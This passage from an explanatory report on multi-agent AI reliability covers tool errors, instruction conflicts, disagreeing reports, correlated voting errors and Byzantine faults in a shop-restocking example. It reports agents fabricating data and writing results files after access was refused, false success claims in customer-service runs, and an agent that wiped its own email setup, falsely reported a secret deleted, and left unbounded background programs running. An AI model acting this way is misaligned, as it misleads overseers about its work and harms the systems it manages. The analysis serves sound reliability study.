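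Removing the failed call caused a more serious problem in the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after a refusal in 95% of cases with the ordinary error, but in only 2% when the software removed the failed call and added the note and guidance to the original request. When the failed call stayed and the same note came in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. Without the new message, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the guidance ended with an order not to call any tool again. Outside the Llama family, the two ways of delivering the note did about equally well on average.

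Woo and colleagues then built the better form into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with broken tools, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for the small models and 10.5 for the large ones. On the tasks from Kraishan's study of loud and quiet failures, the change made no measurable difference. The software had to recognise each error from its wording, and on ToolMaze it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors. A version given the type of each fault did 17 to 19 points better.

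The sentence for temporary faults told the agent that retrying the same call should succeed. This is good advice for reading a stock level but dangerous for placing an order, because the order may have gone through even though the call timed out. Woo and colleagues used only tools without lasting effects in their controlled tests, and they recommend limiting this advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

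In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the new delivery, the agent made a single request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another. In a third to half of these runs, it made up data and wrote a results file anyway.

### Reports of success that are false

The invented results file is a false completion report, in which an agent presents a task as done when the state of the system shows that it isn't. This is worse than an error for downstream agents because they have no reason to stop.

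*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two cases from February 2026. Agents were given email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines, and for two weeks twenty researchers used them and tried to make them fail. One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the message, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. The researcher pressed for a solution and approved a drastic one. Ash then wiped the email set-up on its own machine, which cut off its access to email, and reported that the secret was gone. When Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website, the message was still there.

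In the other case, a researcher asked Ash to write the time into a file and watch whether the entry went out of date. Ash started two background programs and reported that the set-up was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition, so a short request left both running indefinitely on the owner's server. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but it didn't stop either program.

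Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not estimate how often they occur. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice when setting up the agents, which run on that software. The cases show that such reports happen under pressure from users, and other studies give some idea of how often.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 published runs of customer-service agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these (about 6% of all runs) the closing message claimed success. The share varied widely between areas:

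| Area | Failed runs | Share that claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result, for example whether a phone worked again. This suggests that an independent check discourages false reports or exposes them early, but the evidence comes from one area, which may differ from the others in other ways.

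Advani also asked five language models to read the runs and pick out the false successes. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The models tended to accept confident closing language as evidence. A downstream agent that reads only an upstream agent's report faces a similar task with less evidence. Some of the models were old by 2026, and newer ones may do better.

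Agents also give false reports when an action has happened more times than it should. In Li's tests, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had produced a duplicate. The restocking agent reports 600 units on the way when 1,200 are coming because its context contains no confirmation of the first order.

A false report can lead to further actions before anyone notices the error. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that declared a flight booking complete without checking whether the booking page had accepted its input, then entered both flights in a real calendar with a reservation number. Anyone who relied on that calendar would have had two sources, the agent's message and the calendar entry, both based on the same unsupported claim.

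### What a downstream agent can check

The useful check is against the system that the action was supposed to change, not against the report or the upstream agent's own records:

| Report | What to look at |
|---|---|
| "600 units ordered" | The supplier's list, which should show one order and not two |
| "Email deleted" | The mailbox on the provider's server |
| "Handbook attached" | The attachments of the sent message |
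| "Monitoring set up" | The running programs, and when each will stop |
| "Order failed" | The supplier's list, once no request can still be on its way |

The last row matters because a report of failure can be false too. If an agent reports a timeout as "the order failed", the next agent may place the order again. Reports therefore need a third status, "unknown", besides "done" and "failed".

Requiring an explicit status can also make the upstream agent more accurate. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tool results that could not answer the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash never misreported the failure when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned a placeholder marked "redacted" instead of the value, the model invented an answer, presented the placeholder as the answer, or gave a false reason for declining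 in 45.3% of cases. Across all eight kinds of failure the rate was 14.10%. It fell to 0.87% when the instructions required the model to state whether the retrieval was OK or had failed before it answered. An ordinary program can read that status and hold back the handoff if the retrieval failed. But the status covers only what the tool returned to the agent, so it can't reveal a first order whose confirmation never arrived.

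To find out whether the order went through, the storage agent in the shop needs a report with something it can look up, such as "600 units requested at 10:00, key restock-7731, outcome unknown." It can then ask the supplier what happened to the request with that key. If the supplier has an order, the agent can book space for 600 units. If the supplier has none, the order may still be in a queue, so the agent can't rely on that answer until the supplier's longest processing time has passed.

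## Contradictory instructions

An agent can have current figures and working tools and still be unable to follow its instructions. Suppose the orchestrator tells the purchasing agent to order at least 600 units, and a finance agent tells it to spend no more than $5,000. If the supplier charges $10 a unit, $5,000 buys at most 500 units, so no order satisfies both instructions.

The two messages conflict only when the price is above $8.33 a unit. At $8, any order from 600 to 625 units would satisfy both. A program that compares instructions before the work starts would therefore miss the conflict unless it also looked up the price. Two instructions that were compatible in the morning can conflict by the afternoon if the supplier raises its price, and an agent using an outdated price may see a conflict that no longer exists, so checking the price again is a quick first step.

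### What the purchasing agent can do

If the price is still $10, the agent has these options:

| Response | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the cap | Orders 500 units | The shop is 100 units short |
| Obey the minimum | Orders 600 units | The shop overspends by $1,000 |
| Compromise | Orders 550 units | 50 units short and $500 over the cap |
| Ignore the clash | Orders 500 or 600 and reports "order placed" | One sender wrongly believes the agent followed its instruction |
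| Report it | Orders 500 and states that the cap ruled out the other 100 | 100 units short, but the orchestrator can react |
| Ask | Holds the order and asks which limit should give way | No stock is on its way until an answer comes |

A compromise of 550 units breaks both limits, and neither sender asked for it. Ignoring the conflict is a silent failure, because the orchestrator may plan sales for 600 units when only 500 are coming.

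Splitting the purchase into two orders of 300 units, at $3,000 each, would also satisfy the wording of both instructions if the $5,000 cap applies to single orders. The shop would still spend $6,000, so whether this is a sensible solution or a way around the rule depends on what the finance agent meant.

The agent can combine responses by ordering 500 units now, reporting the shortfall and asking about the other 100. This stays within the cap and leaves the decision open, since the shop can buy 100 more units later but may not be able to return them.

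### Where the two limits come from

Who can settle the clash depends on the source of each limit.

If the orchestrator put both limits into one message, they have the same authority, so ranking sources can't resolve the conflict. The orchestrator may have written the minimum when the price was lower. The agent can guess from the wording which limit matters more, but only the orchestrator knows for certain.

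If the limits come from sources with different authority, the agent can follow a rule about which source takes priority. Suppose the shop's owner wrote the cap into the purchasing agent's standing instructions, and the orchestrator sent the minimum in today's task. If standing instructions outrank tasks, the agent orders at most 500 units.

Contradictions are harder to resolve when the sources have equal authority. Suppose the shop has given neither the orchestrator nor the finance agent priority. A common tie-break is to follow the latest message, which works well when one person changes her mind. With two senders, the order of the messages may only reflect when they were written or delivered. The finance agent may never have seen the request for 600 units, in which case its message isn't a revision of it.

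### Who outranks whom

Software usually sends a model its input as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source, such as system, user or tool. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) credits the idea of ranking these sources to Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, whose 2024 instruction hierarchy placed system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs.

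OpenAI has since extended the ranking in its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October, has five levels of authority:

1. Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: further rules from OpenAI, which it can vary through system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds a product on the model.
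4. User: instructions from the person using the product.
5. Guideline: defaults that give way even to hints from the context.

Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, except that an instruction inside a tool result counts if a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it. The model should follow every instruction that has authority unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one, has been replaced by a later one at the same level, or looks like a mistake. OpenAI keeps revising the text. UCSF's list *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to a version of 18 December 2025.

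Under these rules, the finance agent's authority depends on how its message reaches the purchasing agent. If the purchasing agent calls it as a tool, the spending cap arrives as a tool result and has no authority of its own. If the shop's software puts the cap in a user message, it has the user's authority when written as plain text but none when placed in quotation marks. The shop's developer can settle this with one line in the developer message, such as "Treat the finance agent's spending limits as binding."

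Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, deals with groups of agents more directly. It uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Trust generally follows that order, though not as a strict hierarchy. When one Claude directs others, it acts as "an operator and/or user" for each of them, so a subagent should treat the orchestrator much as it would treat a human in that position. The orchestrator should treat whatever the subagents send back as information, not as a command. If a purchasing agent reports "now book space for 600 units", for example, the orchestrator has not received an order.

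Under this scheme, the finance agent is the purchasing agent's peer. The purchasing agent need not follow its instructions unless the orchestrator or the operator has given the finance agent authority. This seems to favour ordering the 600 units. But Anthropic also wants Claude to consider such instructions when working out what its principals want, and an orchestrator that knew about the cap might not want to exceed it.

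Similarly, Anthropic says Claude should be wary of text that claims more authority than it can prove, but less so if the text asks for more caution. If an operator allows swearing and a line of doubtful origin in the user's message forbids it, Claude can follow that line, because it would honour the same request from a user. A spending cap also asks for caution, but obeying it leaves the shop 100 units short.

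When an operator and a user truly disagree, Anthropic wants Claude to side with the operator by default, unless this would, for instance, harm the user or deceive them in damaging ways. Claude should first consider whether the operator simply failed to foresee the situation. If the operator demands formal English and a user writes in French, the operator may have wanted a formal tone or may have wanted English specifically. Anthropic suggests that Claude might then answer formally in both languages. An agent can't combine instructions this way when they require different values for the same thing, such as the quantity in an order.

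OpenAI asks its model to say explicitly when it can't fulfil an instruction, and then to carry out the rest. Anthropic doesn't want its model to deliver "a watered-down version of the task" without explanation. An agent that orders 500 units and reports only "done" would fall short of both companies' guidance.

These texts describe intended behavior. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company's production models do not yet fully match the spec. OpenAI usually writes the spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior, and training can teach models the opposite of what the company intended. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

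### When order matters more than rank

Laddha and colleagues tested which of several clashing instructions a model actually follows. They argue that most earlier tests of the hierarchy can't explain why models break it, because changing the source of an instruction changes three things at once:

- Position: where the instruction stands in the input. A system prompt normally comes first.
- Role: the slot in the chat format that carries it, such as system, user or tool.
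- Label: words in the text that name its source, such as "Operator policy for this deployment".

Laddha and colleagues built a benchmark, WhoWins, that keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only how it reaches the model. Each of its 1,080 scenarios contains up to five instructions, and a reply can satisfy only one of them. In one scenario, an operator's policy, a configuration file, a user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session each demand a different style for the field names in a piece of data, such as camelCase or snake_case. Other scenarios concern which tool to call first, where to save a file, the order of three steps, or whether to refuse an action. A program scores the replies, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgment.

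The researchers sent the operator's policy either in the real system message or in a user message with the same label above it, to separate the effect of the message's role from that of its label. They also placed the policy before or after the opposing instruction, where the model's chat format allowed this, to isolate the effect of position. They tested 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 26 configurations and 1,887,356 scored replies across all models.

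The table shows how often replies followed the first of two contradictory instructions. Each cell gives the range across a family's configurations, counting only replies that clearly followed one of the instructions.

| The instruction that came first | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines in the same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
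| Operator's policy in the system message, against a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When conflicting instructions were in one message, every model usually followed the earlier one. When they were in separate messages, this preference weakened or reversed, and 16 of the 26 configurations followed the later message more often. Under the hierarchy, the models should always have followed the operator's policy, but all the Qwen configurations went against it in most conflicts. If these rates carried over to the shop, a Qwen 3 purchasing agent with the owner's cap in its system message would override the cap to meet the orchestrator's later minimum more than four times out of five.

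OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, which is consistent with its better result, but the model families also differ in other ways. Counting replies in which the model took neither action also weakens the result. The larger gpt-oss model then followed the operator in 51% of replies and the smaller one in 35%.

Laddha and colleagues also found that, when the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed a policy less often at the start of the real system message than when the same text was in a labelled user message. The difference appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, so moving the policy changed the text next to it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In formatting tasks, which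 had no task tools, the system role never reduced how often models followed the policy.

Sending the policy after the competing instruction raised the operator's success by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss, but the policy then won a majority in only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations. Qwen 3.5's chat format rejects a late system message. Another drawback is that any other text that arrives late benefits in the same way.

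A developer might instead number the instructions and tell the model that the lowest number wins. Reasoning helped Qwen models with at least 4 billion parameters follow this rule. Among replies that clearly followed one instruction, the largest Qwen 3.5 model chose the right one 75.67% of the time without reasoning and 95.44% with it. But when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures, every configuration scored below 95%, even with only two priority levels.

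Testing instructions in pairs doesn't reliably show what happens when three conflict. Under a simple theory, Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two options stay the same regardless of what other options are available. If a cap beats a minimum two times out of three, and the minimum beats a storage limit two times out of three, the theory gives the three instructions strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The cap should then win 4/7 of the time, or 57%, when all three conflict. WhoWins tested forecasts of this kind. The forecasts improved in every configuration when they accounted for whether an instruction came before or after the task. Adding a separate strength for each source also improved forecasts for both gpt-oss models and most Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations.

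Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the instructions in WhoWins for the test, and most are single lines of English. In a smaller set that surrounded the instructions with realistic text, gpt-oss followed the operator's policy a further 15 to 30 points less often, while Qwen followed it more often in some cases and less often in others. Hosted commercial models also add instructions and processing that users can't see, so the rates don't transfer to them.

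### Noticing a clash without mentioning it

A wrong choice does less damage if the agent mentions that it had to choose. In WhoWins's tests with two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of them flagged the conflict or hedged. WhoWins searched for fixed keywords, so it may have missed some remarks, but the true rate is probably still low.

Models may notice the clash without mentioning it. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models notice contradictions within a single instruction and whether they report them. They wrote 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, then had GPT-4o add detailed requirements and new ones that contradicted them. One request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. Human annotators checked and corrected the resulting instructions.

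First, the researchers asked 18 models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of real conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 reached 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, while guessing would give about 49%. Several models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worse than guessing.

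The models then received the contradictory instructions as ordinary requests. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o wrote its text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflict most often, but in only 45% of cases. It asked the user for clarification in 36%, and in the other 9% it made its own choice and told the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts more often when there were more of them, in 32% of cases with one or two and 64% with five or six. Qwen2.5-32B identified nearly every instruction with more than two conflicts when asked directly, but in this test it mostly wrote its text without mentioning them.

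The same gap between knowing and acting appeared with outdated memories. For the shop, asking the agent directly before the order, for example "Can you satisfy all of these limits?", may therefore reveal a clash that it would otherwise pass over.

ConInstruct probably overstates how well models handle conflicting instructions, because its annotators removed doubtful conflicts, such as a request for 150 to 200 words combined with a request to be brief. Agents meet many such unclear cases. For example, an instruction to keep costs low may or may not forbid a $6,000 order.

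He and colleagues also found that a requirement was more likely to win if it came later in the instruction, whereas WhoWins found that the first line of a message usually wins. The studies used different models and tasks, and their designs don't show which difference explains the conflicting results. Until someone works that out, developers can't rely on either order to settle a conflict within one message.

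The newest closed model in ConInstruct is from September 2025, and WhoWins tested only open models, so neither study covers the strongest commercial models of 2026.

### What a chain of agents adds

When instructions pass through several agents, a contradiction can become harder to detect. An agent that summarises a task may turn "spend no more than $5,000" into "the budget is around $5,000", and a purchasing agent may then accept $6,000 as close enough. The purchasing agent doesn't have two incompatible limits in its context, so it has no contradiction to report. The handoff tests described earlier showed that rewording alone can lose a restriction.

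An agent can also relay an instruction accurately but leave out who gave it. Suppose the orchestrator combines the owner's cap and a sales agent's wish for 600 units in one message to the purchasing agent: "Order at least 600 units. Keep the total under $5,000." The message contradicts itself, and under Anthropic's rules both parts now have the orchestrator's authority, which is lower than the owner's and higher than the sales agent's. The purchasing agent also doesn't know whom to ask about the conflict.

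Merging the messages can change the outcome even if the agent ignores rank. In WhoWins, putting two instructions in one message instead of two raised the success of the first by 20 to 61 points. An orchestrator that combines the two messages may therefore reverse the purchasing agent's choice, even if it leaves the wording of both limits unchanged.

The claimed source of an instruction can itself influence a model. Laddha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a phrase such as "CEO requires" inside a user message influenced models more than the system role did. An agent that adds "Finance insists" when passing on a request can therefore give it weight that the finance agent never intended, even with no attacker involved.

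Two agents can also resolve the same clash differently. Suppose the purchasing agent and the agent that books storage both receive both limits. The purchasing agent follows the cap and orders 500 units. The storage agent, which received the messages in the other order, follows the minimum and books space for 600. Both choices are defensible and both agents report success, but the shop pays for 100 empty places. If the choices are reversed, 600 units arrive and 100 have nowhere to go. Using the same model for both agents wouldn't rule this out. In the WhoWins tests with three or five clashing instructions, a forecast based on the recorded outcomes of each arrangement was right about which instruction won in only 44% to 70% of replies.

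The fault-injection study MAS-FIRE includes conflicting instructions among the faults it introduces. Developers can prevent some of these conflicts by having one agent or program settle them before the work is divided. The other agents then receive a decision, for example "500 units; the owner's cap of $5,000 ruled out 600". Including the reason lets a later agent see that the number must change if the cap or the price does.

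### Asking, and what it costs

An agent cannot infer from the two messages whether the shop would rather overspend by $1,000 or run short by 100 units. Asking whoever knows the answer, or has the right to decide it, leaves the decision with them and keeps the purchasing and storage agents from making separate guesses.

But agents can ask too much. He and colleagues added a prompt that told four models to look for conflicts and ask for clarification if they found one. The table shows how often each model asked:

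| Model | Conflict present, no prompt | Conflict present, with prompt | No conflict, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Without the prompt, the models asked no needless questions but almost no useful ones. With it, they interrupted the user on 22% to 53% of the consistent instructions.

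Such rates matter most when real conflicts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict. With the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku would ask about 42 of those 50 and also about 209 of the 950 tasks without one (22%). Five out of six questions would be needless, and the people answering them might soon stop reading carefully. These four models date from 2024. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 36% of cases without a special prompt, which suggests some progress, though He and colleagues didn't report its rate of needless questions.

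Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should ask when an instruction is truly ambiguous, but should not ask more than necessary in simple agentic tasks.

Ordinary software can reduce needless questions when the limits are numbers. If the minimum and the cap are separate fields, a program can multiply 600 by the current price, compare the result with $5,000 and raise a question only when the two limits conflict. Software can also make the order tool refuse anything above the cap, so that the agent can't overspend whichever instruction it follows and learns of the problem from the refusal. Neither method helps with instructions such as "keep customers happy" and "keep replies short", which conflict only in some cases and to varying degrees.

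Even a necessary question takes time. The orchestrator may have to pass it to the finance agent or to a person who is asleep, and the storage agent has to wait as well. The stock figure may be out of date by the time the answer arrives, so the purchasing agent should read it again before acting on the answer. Ordering 500 units first shortens the wait for most of the goods but may add a second delivery charge.

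An agent can get a faster answer about conflicting instructions by including the details in its question. If it says only "My instructions conflict", the orchestrator has to find out which instructions and why. The orchestrator could answer this message immediately: "600 units cost $6,000 at today's price of $10, and finance has set a limit of $5,000. I have ordered 500. Should I order the other 100 if finance agrees to $1,000 more?"

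## Agents that report different facts

An owner or an orchestrator can decide which of two instructions takes priority, but can't settle a factual disagreement, such as how many units are in a warehouse, by authority. Suppose the shop runs two stock agents, and one reports 400 units to the purchasing agent while the other reports 250. The sales forecast is 1,000.

### Why the average is wrong

The average of the two figures is 325, which leads to an order for 675 units. How far off that is depends on why the reports differ:

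| Why the reports differ | True stock | Right order | Effect of ordering 675 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second agent counted only the north warehouse | 400 | 600 | 75 too many |
| After the first agent's reading, a customer outside the forecast bought 150 units | 250 | 750 | 75 too few |
| Each agent counted a different warehouse | 650 | 350 | 325 too many |

The shop doesn't have 325 units in any of these cases. Averaging works for estimates of the same quantity that have small, random errors, such as two hand counts of the same shelves that come to 398 and 403. It doesn't help when one figure is simply wrong, or when both are correct but measure different things.

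The purchasing agent can often resolve the conflict if each report states when the agent read the figure, where it came from and what it covers. If both agents read the same table for the same warehouses, the purchasing agent should use the later reading. But if the newer figure of 250 covers only the north warehouse, using it leaves the southern stock out of the total. The source matters if one agent queried the warehouse database and the other opened a spreadsheet exported last week. The reports may also count different things, since 400 units on the shelves and 250 available for sale can both be correct if customers have reserved 150.

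These details don't resolve the conflict if both agents read the same table for the same warehouses in the same minute, because one of them has misread it and it isn't clear from the reports which one. The details can also be wrong. As with instructions, a claimed source can sway a model even when nothing in the transcript confirms it, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026). It is therefore safer for the software that runs the query to attach the source and time than for the agent to write them.

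### What a majority vote assumes

The shop could add a third stock agent and use whichever figure two of the three report. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time, only two answers are possible, and the agents' errors are independent, so that one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

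If three agents are each right 80% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such agents, the figure rises to 98.0%. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem (1785). *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they choose between exactly two options, and they vote independently. If each agent were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one agent alone.

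The hardest assumption to meet is that the agents' mistakes are independent. If the three agents always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

The reports don't show which situation applies. Suppose 250 and 400 seemed equally likely before two of these agents both reported 250. If they observed the stock independently, the chance that 250 is right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94.1%. If the second agent copied the first, the chance is still 80%. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule that sees only the reports can give the correct probability in both cases.

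### Agents that share a model

Agents built on the same model have learned from the same data, so a question that misleads one tends to mislead the others. Different models also share many errors, which limits the benefit of mixing them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Votes among better models may therefore be less independent.

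Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this costs a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli converted their shared errors into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18, so the nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more voters with the same correlation could not raise n above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

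Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But similar results come from questions with firmer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gave three models the same documents for each of 1,189 events and asked whether the event had happened.

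| Task | Voters | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Same task, different sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Which explanation is likelier? (Kohli) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Did the event happen? (Kota) | 3 | 82.4% | 82.9% |

Kota's three models would have reached about 91% if their errors had been independent. (His thesis calls one of them GPT-5 Nano in the method description and GPT-4o in the results.) Voting can still help a developer who doesn't know which model is best, since on Colombian law it beat the models' average score of 74.6%.

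*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models used as judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

### Agents that share a source

An agent that correctly reads a wrong table reports a wrong figure, and so does every other agent that reads the same table. Bara tested this with a small language model that read memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo's figures deviated randomly from the company's true revenue, and the model had to calculate the total, which added errors of its own. If σ² is the variance of the memo's error and ν² the variance of an independent reading error, the average of m readings of one memo has an error variance of:

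σ² + ν²/m

More readings shrink the second term but not the first. In the experiment, even the second term shrank slowly, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo (the correlation was about 0.72). Going from one reading to 32 reduced the standard deviation of the error only from about 96 to 87, for companies with revenue of around 500.

Treating reports from the same source as independent makes confidence grow much faster than accuracy. Bara made this assumption when calculating ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from the same memo. With 16 reports, the range contained it 40.0% of the time when they all came from one memo and 92.7% of the time when each came from a separate memo.

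Software also could not detect the shared source by comparing the wording of the reports. Bara had a program group similar reports. Rewording them changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of real sources changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. This was a deliberately artificial test of one grouping method, but it is a good reason to record what each agent read, so that three stock agents that open the same old spreadsheet are not mistaken for three independent sources.

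### Byzantine fault tolerance

A faulty agent may also tell different agents different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan of attack when some of them may be traitors. A program that reports the same figure as 600 to one agent and 750 to another because of a bug also has a Byzantine fault, even though it isn't malicious.

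Suppose the orchestrator sends the order quantity to the purchasing agent and the storage agent, and one of the three may be faulty. The purchasing agent receives 600, but the storage agent tells it that the orchestrator sent 750. Either the orchestrator sent two different numbers or the storage agent garbled what it received, and the purchasing agent can't tell which. Adding a finance agent as a third receiver resolves this:

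1. The orchestrator sends the quantity to all three receivers.
2. Each receiver tells the other two what it received.
3. Each takes the majority of its three values, or a default agreed in advance if all three differ.

If the orchestrator is faulty and sends 600, 750 and 600, all three receivers end up with the same three values and choose 600. If the storage agent is faulty and passes on 750 instead of 600, the purchasing and finance agents each still have two values of 600 and choose 600.

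*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts that a group generally needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so it needs four members to tolerate one fault and seven to tolerate two. If faulty members can only fall silent, 2f + 1 are enough. The larger bound applies when members can misreport what others told them without being detected, and digital signatures can lower it in some settings.

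The procedure guarantees that all the working members choose the same value, and that they choose the sender's value if the sender works properly. It doesn't guarantee that the value is correct. If the orchestrator calculated 750 from a report that covers only the north warehouse, all four agents can follow the procedure correctly and agree to order 150 units too many. The bound also takes f as given and doesn't predict how many members will fail at once. If seven agents share a model, one confusing table may mislead all seven.

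Instructing language models to agree doesn't make them carry out such a procedure reliably. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse among agents built on small Qwen3 models. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that agreement can fail even with 3f + 1 members or more. Established filtering algorithms, which limit the influence of extreme values, restored agreement when every agent could message every other agent. This suggests leaving the exchange and the counting to ordinary software.

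### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026) reports much better results from language models. Zheng and colleagues arranged seven agents in six topologies, including a chain, a star and a complete graph, in which every agent is connected to every other. Under the classical bound, a group of seven can tolerate two faulty members, but in the main experiment the researchers made six faulty.

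Their method weights each answer by confidence, in three steps:

1. Each agent answers and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. An agent connected to a more confident one adopts that agent's answer.
3. The group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

The score comes either from the agent, which states its own confidence, or from a probe of the model's internal activations, trained to estimate whether the answer is right. The tasks were school mathematics problems and safety questions, which test whether a model responds appropriately to requests that are dangerous or only sound so. In the tests of stated confidence, all ten safety questions were harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game, and an agent should answer them. In the probe tests, five of the ten were unsafe, such as how to plan someone's death. The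 table shows the share of individual agents that were right before and after step 2:

| Topology | Stated confidence, mathematics | Stated confidence, safety | Probe, either task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 70% → 90% | 26% → 30% | 14% → 100% |
| Star, working agent at the centre | 61% → 100% | 21% → 43% | 14% → 100% |
| Random graph | 64% → 91% | 24% → 23% | 14% → 57% |
| Layered graph | 66% → 79% | 30% → 36% | 14% → 57% |
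| Tree | 59% → 73% | 20% → 9% | 14% → 57% |
| Chain | 70% → 81% | 31% → 31% | 14% → 43% |
| Star, faulty agent at the centre | 67% → 69% | 17% → 4% | 14% → 29% |

With the probe, the group's final answer was always right in every topology. With stated confidence, it was right on 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

These results don't overturn the classical bound, because the "faulty" agents were only weaker models. In the tests of stated confidence, the working agent used GPT-4o mini and the faulty ones used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none of them deliberately sent different answers to different neighbours. Many faulty agents also answered correctly. In mathematics, about 65% of the agents were right at the start, compared with the 14% that would have been right if all six faulty agents had been wrong.

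In the probe tests, all six faulty agents started out wrong, but they ran the same model with almost no randomness, so they probably gave much the same wrong answer, leaving the probe only two answers to rank per question. For each task, the researchers picked ten questions that the stronger model got right and the weaker one got wrong. Even for ten questions drawn at random, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%. The probe also requires access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong.

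### Can agents judge their own confidence?

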